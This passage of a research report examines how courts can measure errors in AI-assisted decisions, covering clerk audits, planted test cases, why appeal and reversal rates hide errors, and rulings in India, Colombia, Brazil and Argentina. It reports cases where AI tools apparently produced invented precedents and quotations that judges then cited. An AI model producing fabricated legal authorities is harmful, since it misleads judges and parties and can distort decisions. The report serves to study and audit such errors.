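Together the clerks found 58 different errors, so about 42 of the estimated 100 escaped both. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Because the clerks found only 12 errors in common, the total could range from roughly 65 to 130 through chance alone.

The calculation assumes that the clerks find errors independently, so that the second clerk is as likely to find an error the first clerk missed as one the first clerk found. In practice, some errors are easier to see than others. If a batch has 50 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and each clerk finds 30 of the obvious errors and five of the subtle ones, both clerks would find about 18 of the same errors, nearly all obvious. The formula would then give 68 errors instead of 150. A court that used this estimate would conclude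 that its clerks had missed about 16 errors when they had missed nearly 100.

The estimate can also be too high. If the clerks look for different things, such as names and dates, they will find few errors in common, which inflates the estimate. Needless corrections inflate it too. If ten of the first clerk's 40 "errors" were matters of taste that the second clerk ignored, the estimate should be 75, not 100. Shared blind spots are probably the more common problem in a court, because clerks in the same registry learn the same habits from the same judges.

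In *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, Spencer (2008) examined a more general family of methods that estimate error rates from agreement among fallible judges. He showed that under widely applicable conditions these methods underestimate the judges' error rates, because they are in effect equivalent to assuming whichever version of the truth makes the judges' errors smallest.

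His clearest example comes from a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates. Researchers asked them in three different ways whether they had received a failing or near-failing grade. The graduates' answers were consistent, so for one of the questions the model estimated that only 2.1% of those with a bad grade had failed to report it. According to the university's records, the figure was 26.2%. Graduates who hid a bad grade in one answer presumably hid it in all three. Two clerks who share a mistaken idea of what counts as a consumer claim would also give consistent answers.

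Spencer also discusses an attempt to estimate how often American judges and juries get criminal verdicts wrong. It used 411 burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s with a record of both the jury's verdict and the judge's own view. With two deciders, the data give three independent numbers, too few to determine the five unknowns. The analysts solved this with a technique from Hui and Walter's *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, which uses two populations with different rates of the condition and assumes that the error rates are the same in both. They estimated that juries acquitted 19.2% of guilty defendants and that judges never convicted an innocent one. But the second estimate had a standard error of 40 percentage points, so it is almost no evidence of how often judges convict innocent defendants.

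A court could try the same technique with clear and noisy recordings, which contain different numbers of transcription errors. But clerks probably miss a larger share of the errors in noisy recordings, which would violate the assumption that they catch the same share in both.

### Planting errors without harming anyone

Seeding live cases with errors is risky because clerks will miss some of them. In Court B, clerks would miss 160 of 200 planted errors, and those 160 would reach the judge unless someone removed them. Live seeding is therefore most dangerous in courts where clerks miss the most errors, which are also the courts with the most to learn from it.

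Its defenders can reply that the tool already puts 1,200 wrong suggestions into Court B's cases and that clerks miss 960 of them. Adding another 200, all listed so that the court can remove them, is a small extra risk if it leads the court to fix the rest. This argument is good for labels, where software can restore the correct entry as soon as the clerk has finished, but much weaker for judgments. To test whether a judge notices a false statement, the court has to let him read it, and he may form a view of a real passenger's claim based on a fact the court invented. Restoring the text afterwards doesn't undo that. A party who found out could fairly ask why the court had put a false statement in her file.

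The Houston Forensic Science Center, a US crime laboratory, avoids this by inventing whole cases. It started doing this after what *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes as a notorious public failure at its predecessor. Hundl and colleagues report that between September 2015 and the end of 2018 the laboratory sent 973 invented cases through its ordinary workflow, with fictitious names, real-looking case numbers and evidence such as spiked blood samples. By 2018 it aimed for invented cases to make up 5% of each section's completed work. Staff finished 901 of the cases, all satisfactorily by the laboratory's own standards, and recognised 51 as fakes.

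Several of the laboratory's precautions would suit a court. A quality division separate from the testing sections prepares the cases. Police officers agreed to let the division submit requests in their names, and it tells them when it does, so that an analyst who phones an officer about a case will not discover the test. A court would need similar agreements with the lawyers named on mock petitions. The laboratory also keeps its fake fingerprints and DNA profiles out of state and national databases. A court would likewise have to keep mock cases out of its public register and its statistics, where a few hundred extra judgments could make it look more productive than it is.

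Analysts recognised fakes by details that the quality division had not thought about. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would hold it. Clerks read petitions all day and would probably spot a mock claim just as quickly if it was too tidy or lacked the usual attachments. Houston gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for identifying a fake and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. This encourages them to report fakes, so the laboratory can exclude those cases from its results and make the next ones more convincing. But it also made analysts very alert to the programme, so a detection rate measured this way applies only while the programme is running.

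The satisfactory results need some caution, because the laboratory counted some fingerprint cases as satisfactory if the examiner used the correct technique, even when no print appeared. In one drug case, two people missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint analysis, so the laboratory added a third check. In one case, an analyst found methamphetamine in a sample meant to contain only cocaine, because the people who prepared it had contaminated it. A court that plants errors should check that it prepared the test correctly before concluding that a clerk was wrong.

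Houston also runs masked second examinations. Normally, a second firearms examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions. When the laboratory hid them, the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of 40 cases (20%). They resolved all eight by discussion, without a third examiner. The examiners knew they were taking part, so the rate in routine work may differ. Even so, the result suggests that many disagreements can go unnoticed when the second examiner has already seen the first one's conclusions.

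The expense is mainly staff time, and the laboratory's experience suggests that a programme needs at least two full-time people. In a registry with a backlog, those two people would not be clearing cases, although a court that only planted wrong labels could automate most of the work.

A cheaper method is to run the AI tool on cases the court has already decided, have auditors establish the right answers, and then ask clerks to review the tool's output. No litigant can be harmed, because the judgments are final. The errors are also ones the tool really makes, so the test avoids the problem of planted errors that are too easy to spot. Worledge and colleagues did this in Los Angeles with law students as the reviewers. Their assistant was wrong on 2% to 13% of files, depending on the requirement. Clerks usually know they are working on old files, however, so they will probably detect more errors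 than they would in normal work. A court can reduce this effect by giving closed files new numbers and mixing them into the normal queue, provided it stops the results from reaching the original parties.

The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data-protection regulator, suggests running such tests as "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers contribute something meaningful. The ICO lists these only as an option to consider, but it expects organisations to log overrides, which by itself gives only $o$.

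### Courts that have checked

The examples of courts checking accuracy come from the United States, and none fully tests how well staff catch an AI tool's mistakes.

The review of debt cases in Los Angeles is the closest to a blind audit, although it examined the court's own work before the court used any AI assistant. Judges and court attorneys helped write the review rules. Among 188 cases where the court had granted default judgment, the reviewers found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, 10% should have led to a smaller award and 32% needed an amended filing first. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand erroneous default judgments a year in debt cases.

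The court caught none of the six faulty requests in the random sample of 92, but six is too few to estimate how often it catches them. A court that normally caught a third of faulty requests would still miss all six nearly one time in 11.

Two accounts of document-sorting software give high accuracy figures without describing a blind check. In Palm Beach County, Florida, staff audited every document that the software handled in a 2018 pilot. *humanizing justice*, published by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, gives the accuracy as 98% to 99%. *Improving document processing with automation*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), describes a tool that began at about 60% and improved to almost 95% as staff reviewed its decisions and gave feedback. Checking every document avoids sampling error, but not automation bias if the checker can see the software's answer. Like Prometea's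 96%, the 95% may be an acceptance rate. If it is, and staff caught half of the errors, the real accuracy was about 90%. Both accounts say the software did better than people. Testing that claim requires a human error rate measured in the same way, which a court could get by having clerks sort the same documents without seeing the software's labels.

Courts are also testing tools that do more than sort documents. The Pulitzer Center reports that the Los Angeles court has a contract worth about $314,000 with Learned Hand, whose software acts as an AI clerk for judges, and that Riverside County is testing the software under a $10,000 agreement. Attorneys in Riverside mainly use it to draft research memos that help judges reach decisions. The company said it tests for accuracy and bias but had not published any results. Published results would give these courts $q$, but they would still have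 to measure $d$ with their own attorneys.

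## What appeal and reversal rates can show about AI-assisted decisions

Appeals do catch errors, but several steps have to happen before an error leads to a reversal, and a court's statistics cover only the last few. A court that has never tested its clerks can still cite its low reversal rate, arguing that if AI were putting errors into judgments, losing parties would complain and appeal judges would agree with some of them.

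### From an error to a reversal

Suppose a court issues 10,000 AI-assisted decisions, and 500 of them contain an error that changes who wins or how much they receive. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | Decisions | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-assisted decisions | 10,000 | |
| Decision contains a consequential error | 500 | 5% |
| Losing party notices the error | 150 | 30% |
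| Losing party appeals | 60 | 40% |
| Higher court admits the appeal | 48 | 80% |
| Higher court reverses | 24 | 50% |

The court can truthfully report that successful appeals overturned only 24 of its AI-assisted decisions, or 0.24%. But 5% of the decisions were wrong, about 21 times as many, and 476 of those still stand. The 24 reversals are also 40% of the appeals against wrong decisions and 50% of those the higher court admitted, so a percentage for successful appeals means little without its denominator.

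Most of the errors drop out at the first step because nobody notices them. The stranded passenger would spot the false sentence about the hotel, but a party whose judgment leaves out a helpful precedent would probably need a lawyer to notice. Brazilian courts also don't have to tell the parties that AI helped write a judgment. If the court mentioned AI in only one judgment in ten, readers of the record could link only two or three of the 24 reversals to the tool.

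Cost removes many of the errors that people do notice. Li (2025), in *Online Courts and the Expansion of Litigation*, uses a standard model in which a person takes no action over a dispute when

$$p \le \frac{c}{J}$$

Here $p$ is her estimate of the chance of winning, $c$ is the cost of litigating, including time and effort, and $J$ is the amount at stake. The same rule applies to appeals. The passenger has lost 3,000 reais. If an appeal would cost her 1,200 reais in fees and lost time, it is worthwhile only if she thinks her chance of winning is above 40%. At the same cost, someone who had lost 50,000 reais would need a chance of only 2.4%. A court that uses AI mainly for small, repetitive claims will therefore see few appeals even if the drafts are bad.

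Travel adds to the cost of an appeal. Guo reasons that this may have led small firms in China to give up on appeals to the top court in Beijing, even when they would probably have won.

AI can also influence which appeals a higher court admits. Nunes (2022), in *O Uso de Inteligência Artificial no STJ*, interviewed the chiefs of staff of ministers at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most questions of federal law. The court's AI tools appeared especially useful in the office of its president, which screens incoming appeals against a list of requirements. One tool, Sócrates 2.0, identifies an appeal's legal basis, the provisions the lower court allegedly violated and the legal questions the appeal may raise. If the software mislabels an appeal and nobody corrects the label, the court may refuse to admit an appeal that would have exposed an error in the lower court's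 judgment.

Finally, the higher court has to recognise the error. It may not do so if the appeal judges rely on the same faulty transcript as the trial judge, as in the passenger's case, or on the same software. China's Same Type Case Reference system uses software to find similar cases and draft judgments, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025). If both courts use such a system and it retrieves the wrong line of cases, the appeal judge will see the same apparent support for the decision as the trial judge did. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (University of Cologne, 2026) argues that appeals in China are becoming less meaningful because decisions already carry "the weight of algorithmic legitimacy". If so, reversals could fall without decisions getting better.

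### Why appealed cases are unrepresentative

Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) makes the best argument for using appeals to find errors. Litigants often know things about a mistaken decision that the court doesn't. If disappointed litigants can appeal, the higher court can use that knowledge while hearing only a fraction of cases, which may be cheaper than improving every trial.

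The argument holds only if litigants can recognise errors and the higher court can verify them. Both conditions are met for the false sentence about the hotel, provided somebody plays the recording. They are much less likely to be met for an omitted precedent or a claim filed under the wrong subject, because the party has no special knowledge of either. Appeals are therefore better at finding AI errors about events the parties witnessed than errors in legal research or sorting.

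In Shavell's model, which *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* discusses, people bring only legitimate appeals. In practice, people also appeal sound decisions, because they misjudge their chances or want to postpone paying. Suppose that 540 parties in the invented court appeal decisions that contain no error, and the higher court reverses 54 of those decisions because its judges weigh the evidence differently. The court then has 600 appeals and 78 reversals, a reversal rate of 13%. Only 24 of the 78 reversals correct one of the 500 errors.

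Selection theory goes further and explains which disputes the parties choose to fight. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that litigated disputes are neither a random nor a representative sample of all disputes. Their model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant fell short of the legal standard. If he fell short at all, the plaintiff wins. Neither side knows exactly where on the line the case lies, so each makes an estimate that contains some error. They go to trial if

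$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

$P_p$ and $P_d$ are the plaintiff's and defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. $C$ is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, $S$ is their combined cost of settling, and $J$ is the sum at stake. If the two estimates are close, both sides can save money by settling.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, use an example to show why close cases are more likely to go to trial. Suppose the defendant's estimate of where the case lies is one standard deviation (a typical estimating error) less favourable to the plaintiff than her own. If she thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, she puts her chances of winning at 50% and he puts them at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If she thinks it lies two standard deviations on the losing side, she puts them at 2.2% and he at 0.1%, a gap of about two points. The first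 pair may well go to trial, but the second almost certainly won't.

Priest and Klein predicted that if both sides had the same amount at stake, plaintiffs would tend to win about half of trials whatever the legal standard. They concluded that nothing can be learned about the law or the quality of the cases from win rates. If the same held exactly for appeals, higher courts would reverse about half of appealed decisions, whether AI had caused errors in 1% or 10% of judgments.

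*Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), an American article on employment discrimination cases, warned that if appellate cases are a tiny and unrepresentative share of disputes, drawing broader conclusions from them is risky.

The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence for the 50% prediction. In one American study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed medical malpractice files, including those for settled claims. Of the claims involving a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. If there were 100 claims of each kind, 33 would reach trial and ten of those would involve an error. The trials alone would suggest that about 30% of claims involved errors, when the real figure would be 50%.

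Another study, by Klerman, used private criminal prosecutions from the thirteenth century. Judges began to disregard settlements and take jury verdicts in the settled cases, so Klerman could compare those verdicts, which would normally have stayed hidden, with verdicts in cases the parties had fought. Guilty verdict rates in the two groups differed by a factor of more than two. But selection effects aren't universal. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found that the expected value of trial awards was almost the same as the value of settlements.

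Klerman and Lee argue, as they had in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014), that researchers can often learn something about the law by comparing win rates between judges or over time. Priest and Klein's result that win rates are uninformative holds only in the limit, when both sides predict outcomes so accurately that almost every case settles. Priest and Klein believed that about 99% of American cases settled, but later research put the figure at around two-thirds, and often at 20% or lower in other countries, so selection is only partial. According to Gelbach (2016), their model's rule for when cases go to trial has also lost favour because it is hard to derive from the parties' best choices, although some newer papers still use it.

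Their reply helps a court that wants to compare reversal rates before and after it adopted an AI tool, provided the tool didn't also change who appeals. That condition is hard to meet, because a more fluent judgment may persuade a losing party that she had no case, and faster decisions may encourage people to bring smaller claims. Even where few cases settle, the appealed cases may be far from representative, because losing parties can accept a judgment instead of appealing.

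Selection may also affect the two sides differently. Priest and Klein predicted that the side with more at stake would win more often. Klerman and Lee found only weak support for this in the most rigorous test, in which plaintiffs won 3.8% less often when the defendant had higher stakes. Newer models predict that the better-informed side will win more often. In a small-claims court, the airline probably has both advantages. It receives hundreds of judgments and can notice the same false sentence in many of them, while the passenger sees only one judgment. It may also appeal a judgment of 3,000 reais to avoid losing similar cases later. Errors that hurt companies could therefore lead to more reversals than equally common errors that hurt passengers.

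### How often people challenge decisions

To interpret appeals against AI-assisted decisions, a court needs to know how often people challenged its decisions before it used AI. Nunes's data give a partial baseline for the STJ. They cover its serving ministers from January 2015 to June 2022, before and after some of them began to use AI.

| Final decisions per minister in an average month | Number |
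|---|---|
| Main cases | 1,144 |
| Internal appeals (*agravo interno*) | 215 |
| Internal appeals (*agravo regimental*) | 69 |
| Motions for clarification (*embargos de declaração*) | 111 |

In an internal appeal, a party asks a panel of the court to review a decision that one minister made alone. In a motion for clarification, a party asks whoever made the decision to fix an omission, contradiction, unclear passage or obvious mistake. Allowing for months without data, the ministers decided about one challenge of either kind for every three main cases, and about one motion for clarification for every ten. Some of these motions probably concerned rulings on earlier challenges, so parties may have filed them against fewer than one in ten main decisions.

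Motions for clarification are a natural way to fix many AI errors. If the passenger points out that the judgment contradicts her recorded testimony and the judge corrects it, the correction does not appear in statistics on appeals to a higher court. The judge who signed the draft also decides whether it was faulty, so this route may be less reliable than an appeal. A court should therefore count motions for clarification separately and record how many succeed and why.

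Nunes's figures show how many challenges the ministers decided but not how many succeeded, so they give no reversal rate. They are also a poor baseline for Brazil's small-claims courts, where parties may have too little at stake to keep challenging a decision, and for India, where procedures and types of appeal differ. Those courts need their own rates for each type of case.

China's internet courts resemble a small-claims registry, handling disputes over matters such as online purchases, loans and copyright. According to China Justice Observer, the parties did not appeal in 98.3% of cases at the Beijing Internet Court, the court heard 95.2% of cases under a summary procedure, and the average trial lasted 37 minutes. The low appeal rate could mean that the judgments were good, that the cases were simple or that the sums were too small to fight over. It also means that higher courts may examine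 very few of the decisions.

Li's average for internet-related disputes was much higher, at 10% across 321 Chinese cities between 2010 and 2020. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Li's average gives every city equal weight in each half-year, however few cases it had. Some cities had only one case, so their appeal rate was 100% if that case was an appeal.

### Appeals after courts adopted new technology

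We found no appeal rates for any high-backlog court that separate cases where AI was used from cases where it wasn't. The closest studies compare cities, provinces or judges' offices that adopted a technology with those that hadn't, so they can't show whether a particular reversed decision involved an AI suggestion.

In a conference draft, Li examined the internet courts that China opened in Hangzhou in 2017 and in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. Litigants file claims, submit evidence and attend hearings online, and the courts offer AI risk assessments and procedural guidance. Li compared 114,118 published judgments from these three cities and others, and estimated that an internet court added about 1,695 cases per city every half-year. The appeal rate fell by an estimated 15 percentage points, or 11 points after adjusting for differences in wealth, population and mobile phone use. The adjusted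 estimate has a standard error of six points, so the true fall could be close to zero.

Li interprets a low appeal rate as a sign of fairness, because people who receive a fair judgment are more likely to accept it. But the internet courts also changed which cases went to court. Li's model predicts that cheaper filing will bring in disputes that people would otherwise have settled or dropped, and many of those are probably too small to be worth appealing. A sudden rise in new cases could also lower the appeal rate until the appeals catch up.

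Growth in procedural cases, such as withdrawals and rejected filings, may be another explanation, since these may draw fewer appeals, but the figures don't show that their share of cases rose. Internet courts added about 1,037 procedural cases and 624 cases about the substance of a dispute per half-year, and procedural cases already made up about two-thirds of the average city's total.

Li also measured the quality of the judgments by having Alibaba's language model Qwen3 score 9,526 of them from 0 to 100 for clarity, findings of fact, legal reasoning and justification. Relative to other cities, scores rose by 1.6 points in Hangzhou but fell by 5.7 in Beijing and 3.0 in Guangzhou. The Beijing fall is fairly large, at about 80% of a standard deviation. For the three cities combined, Li estimated a fall of 2.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1, and concluded that there was no significant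 overall decline.

Falling appeals coincided with lower scores in two of the three cities. This doesn't prove that those courts made more errors, because the model scored only the text of each judgment, and a well-written judgment can contain a false fact. Each city's estimate also depends on a single court, so Li's small standard errors probably understate the uncertainty. But a court that looked only at appeals would have missed the possible decline.

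Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that China's three internet courts handled 70,635 cases in 2023 and had better reversal and remand rates than traditional courts (a remand sends a case back to the lower court for another decision). The internet courts specialise in a narrow range of disputes, while traditional courts also hear other kinds, so a fair comparison would need similar cases from both. Even then, it would measure the whole online system, of which AI is only one part.

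*Algorithm as Manager* (Zuo, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of an algorithm, though this one assigned cases to judges and did not draft or recommend decisions. Some Chinese provinces replaced manual assignment with a machine-learning system and others with random assignment. Zuo used 66 million case documents to compare provinces before and after each change. Her measure of court performance combined appeal rates, reversal rates and the number of cases processed.

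The machine-learning system had no detectable effect on performance. Random assignment of cases lowered performance by 0.054 standard deviations, mainly because appeal rates rose. The decline may have occurred because experienced judges no longer received the more complex cases. These preliminary results suggest that appeal rates can rise because of who decides a case, even when an AI tool's suggestions don't change. The performance index is also hard to use for measuring errors because it combines appeals with the number of cases processed, so a court that handled more cases and lost more appeals could get the same score.

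Nunes's study of the STJ has a similar problem. On average, ministers who used AI decided about 884 more main cases and 46 more motions for clarification a month. Nunes counts both as gains in productivity, but the extra motions might mean that more decisions contained omissions or contradictions. In that case, some of the measured gain would be work spent fixing mistakes.

AI use doesn't appear to have made challenges more common per decision. The 46 extra motions amount to about five for every 100 extra decisions, compared with nearly ten per 100 for the court as a whole. This estimate is rough, because Nunes relied on interviews in October 2022 to learn which offices used AI, and his first models did not account for changes from year to year. When he accounted for those changes and separated the court's sections, only the public-law section showed a clear increase in motions linked to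 AI. The tools also mainly sorted cases and found precedents, so the results may not apply to generative drafting.

Other studies and announcements focus on speed. *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness* (Lou, 2025) found that AI transcription and a later reform that removed clerks from trials improved efficiency and "judicial effectiveness" in Chinese courts. Its data included livestreams of trials, which an auditor could also use to check the transcripts.

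In Shenzhen, each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to South China Morning Post's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. If 5% of decisions were wrong in both years, each judge would have made about 37 wrong decisions in 2025, up from about 25. About 50% more people would have received a wrong decision, and appeals courts would have had more work, even though the error rate stayed the same.

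### How both rates can fall while errors rise

Suppose the invented court adopts a new drafting tool, and its appeal and reversal rates both fall the next year. The table gives two explanations. In the first, the tool makes more errors, but its fluent text makes them harder to notice, so fewer parties think an appeal is worthwhile and appeal judges are more likely to trust the judgment. In the second, the tool reduces errors, and people notice and contest the remaining ones at the same rate as before.

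| | Before the tool | After: errors rise | After: errors fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Decisions with a consequential error | 500 | 800 | 188 |
| Errors noticed by the losing party | 150 | 120 | 56 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 60 | 36 | 23 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions that the higher court admits | 48 | 27 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions reversed | 24 | 9 | 9 |
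| Appeals against sound decisions | 540 | 364 | 377 |
| Sound decisions reversed | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| **Appeal rate, as a share of all decisions** | **6%** | **4%** | **4%** |
| **Reversal rate, as a share of all appeals** | **13%** | **9%** | **9%** |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 476 | 791 | 179 |

The court would publish the same appeal and reversal rates in either case, although one version of the tool leaves more than four times as many wrong decisions standing as the other. Both rates would look like an improvement on the previous year. An audit of 300 randomly chosen decisions that nobody appealed could separate the two explanations, because it would find about 24 errors in the first case and about five in the second.

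Reversals can also rise without any increase in errors. If the court started telling parties that software had drafted their judgments and offering them the recordings, they might notice 60% of errors instead of 30%. If nothing else changed, the number of wrong decisions reversed would double from 24 to 48, although the court had made the same 500 errors. A court that judged its AI by the number of successful appeals would see the tool's record get worse and might regret telling parties about it.

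## How courts have ruled on challenges to AI-written decisions

When judges have learned that AI probably wrote part of a decision, the result has depended as much on the legal test they applied as on what the AI got wrong. Courts in India and Colombia have set aside decisions that relied on invented precedents or quotations, but an Indian High Court upheld an order that cited four precedents that don't exist. A Brazilian panel annulled two judgments without identifying a mistake in either. An Argentine appeals court annulled a conviction because the judgment still contained a line of chatbot text, and the province's highest court then undid the annulment. The number of successful challenges therefore doesn't show how many errors AI made, even among cases where its use is known.

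### Invented precedents and a decision set aside

The strictest rule comes from the Supreme Court of India's decision of 2 July 2026 in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr*. A bank had asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loan. The tribunal agreed in August 2024, citing six authorities. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of the guarantor, appealed to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal and lost in September 2025. The appeal tribunal listed all six authorities by name and noticed nothing wrong with them.

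Singh's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the tribunal's six authorities were fake, and the judges checked them. Three did not exist. Two were real judgments with correct references, but they did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The sixth had a real reference but the wrong case name, and the paragraph quoted from it did not exist. Looking up the references would have caught four of the six, but catching the other two would have required opening the judgments and searching for the quoted text.

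Singh may also have missed the problem at first. The Supreme Court's summary of her first appeal mentions two arguments, about a corporate reorganisation and a renewed loan letter, and neither concerned the citations. The invented authorities therefore stood for 22 months, although the losing side had a strong reason to challenge them.

The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited the cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The judgment records no admission by the tribunal that it used AI. The Supreme Court seems to have inferred that the tribunal had used it from the kind of mistakes the court found.

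The judges held that a decision that relies on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", and that courts must set it aside even if only "an iota" of the invented material entered the reasoning, whether or not it affected the result. They set aside both tribunals' decisions and asked the first tribunal to decide the bank's application again, preferably within two weeks, without expressing an opinion on who should win. The appeal tribunal had also relied on a clause that kept the guarantee in force after a merger, so the bank may well win again. The reversal shows that the tribunal cited cases that don't exist, but it doesn't show that the outcome was wrong.

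The judges also limited their ruling to fake material presented as court precedent, and said that it doesn't affect the rightful use of AI. The ruling would probably not help the airline passenger, because a transcript that drops the word "not" distorts evidence rather than case law.

Indian judges have applied similar reasoning to officials. The Indian Express' *AI ‘hallucination’ again in a court order, SC talks of ‘institutional concern’* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the Bombay High Court quashed a tax assessment that relied on non-existent cases to add more than 220 million rupees to a company's income.

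Colombia's Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Justicia) set aside an order on narrower grounds in *STC17832-2025* (2025). Irma Chadid was trying to collect a debt through a case that had been inactive for more than two years, long enough for a court to close it under Colombian law. One morning in July 2024, she asked the court to seize money that the debtor earned from the city government. That afternoon, the debtor asked the court to close the case. An appeal court in Sincelejo closed it, holding that a request made after the two years had passed could not restart the two-year period. It supported this with quotations from two Supreme Court judgments.

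Chadid argued that her request had come first. The Supreme Court judges looked up the quotations. Both judgments existed and dealt with inactive cases, but neither contained the quoted words. One had a similar passage, under which any step could interrupt the period if it moved the case towards a resolution. The sentence that had defeated Chadid, that a late step has no effect, was in neither judgment.

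The Supreme Court found that the error was central because the appeal court had based its conclusion only on those quotations. It held that the order violated Chadid's right to due process, and it gave the appeal court 48 hours to decide again.

In the Colombian ruling, the judges did not find that AI produced the quotations. A person could have written one of them from memory and added quotation marks, especially the one with a close match. The judges did cite warnings about AI from T-323 of 2024, a ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court, and said that the duty to verify sources applies in every context.

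T-323 arose from a health-care claim for a child with autism, in which the appeal judge had asked ChatGPT questions. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had used the chatbot only after deciding the case and giving his own reasons. But it warned that hallucinations the judge doesn't notice can make the stated reasons for a decision false, which can violate due process. It also said that the need to clear a backlog does not excuse judges for including unchecked AI text.

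### Invented precedents and an order upheld

The best evidence of an AI error comes from a case where the challenge failed. Two defendants in a land dispute in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, asked the trial judge to strike out a report by a lawyer the court had appointed to inspect the property. They alleged that the lawyer had colluded with the plaintiffs and not used an official surveyor. In August 2025 the judge refused, citing four judgments that did not exist, including one dated 1071.

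The defendants' lawyer questioned the trial judge's references in the Andhra Pradesh High Court (2026), which asked the judge to explain. She replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed its references were genuine, but had since failed to find them in any law journal or official database. The legal database Indian Kanoon lists the High Court's judgment under the wrong name, *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority*.

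The High Court accepted her explanation and upheld the order. It held that non-existent citations were no reason to set the order aside if the trial judge had stated the correct law and applied it correctly to the facts. If the AI had led her to get either wrong, the High Court would have had to intervene. Citing real precedents, it found that the inspector's report was only a piece of evidence, which the defendants could still contest at trial, so the order had done them no harm.

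This counts as an unsuccessful challenge in appeal statistics, even though the judge admitted that the AI had invented the authorities she cited. A court that measured AI errors by its reversal rate would record no error in this case.

The defendants went to the Supreme Court of India, where two judges agreed on 27 February 2026 to look into the case, *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr*. The judges declared that basing a decision on fake judgments was misconduct and "not an error in the decision making". They barred the trial court from relying on the inspector's report for the time being, asked the government's two senior law officers and the Bar Council to respond, appointed a senior lawyer to assist them, and listed the case again for 10 March.

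The same two judges, P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe, decided Singh's appeal in July. Their judgment doesn't mention the Andhra Pradesh ruling, but the High Court's test is very unlikely to still be good law. The High Court asked whether the invented cases had led to a wrong result, which no longer matters under the Supreme Court's judgment.

Calling such errors misconduct may also make them harder to detect. There is no doubt about AI's role in the Vijayawada case because the judge explained candidly what she had done. A judge who expects a misconduct finding has less reason to be open.

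### Annulled without an identified mistake

On 5 September 2025, a panel that hears small-claims appeals in Brazil's Federal District annulled two judgments because of a warning printed on them. The Tribunal de Justiça do Distrito Federal e dos Territórios' *Acórdão Nº 2040029* reproduces the warning, which was in large red letters. The warning told the parties that the decision had been produced with the help of AI, that a person had checked all of the AI's output, and that errors could not be ruled out completely because the technology was at an early stage.

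In the first case, Banco Inter had appealed in a dispute with a customer. The panel raised the question of the notice and unanimously annulled the judgment. It held that judges cannot delegate their responsibility for a decision or excuse themselves in advance for its mistakes. It also found no clear sign of human reasoning or an individual assessment of the evidence. The panel sent the case back for a new judgment without pointing to any false statement in the old one.

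*Acórdão Nº 2040194*, from the Tribunal de Justiça do Distrito Federal e dos Territórios, concerned a Banco do Brasil customer who lost money to a caller posing as a bank employee. The lower court found her partly to blame and ordered the bank to repay 8,678.58 reais, half her loss. Both sides appealed. The bank denied any responsibility, and the customer wanted double repayment and damages for distress. Neither complained about AI, but the panel again raised the issue of AI itself and annulled the judgment, this time by a majority.

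The third judge on that panel would have decided the case on its merits and rejected the customer's whole claim. According to her dissent, the judge who wrote the panel's ruling had voted to reject both appeals and keep the lower court's judgment, which the panel annulled.

The panel's objection to the notice is reasonable, because judges can tell the parties about the use of AI without saying that they can't vouch for the result. But the CNJ's Resolution 615/2025 doesn't require judges to mention AI in a judgment at all, and the same text without the red notice would probably have gone to an ordinary decision on the merits. A cautious judge would therefore be safest leaving the notice out, and the parties would then lose their easiest way of learning that software wrote part of their judgment.

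In the Argentine case, text written by a chatbot revealed that the judge had used AI. In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, Chubut, sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The case rested largely on security-camera footage and an expert's comparison of the footage with Payalef, his clothes and his car. The defence had argued that there were no proper records of how the police obtained the footage, and that the expert's report was dated later than the examination date the defence had been given. The judge rejected both arguments in point IV of his judgment.

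Payalef appealed, mainly over the evidence. While examining that complaint, the appeals judges found this sentence just above the heading of point IV: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste" (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025, translated from Spanish).

The appeals court annulled the judgment on its own initiative in October 2025 and ordered a new trial. The judge had not recorded his use of AI, so neither the parties nor the appeals court could know what he had asked the chatbot or trace his reasoning. Carina Estefanía, who wrote the first opinion, inferred from the names in point IV of the judgment that he had probably shared confidential details with the chatbot. She thought it likely enough that he had delegated the decision itself.

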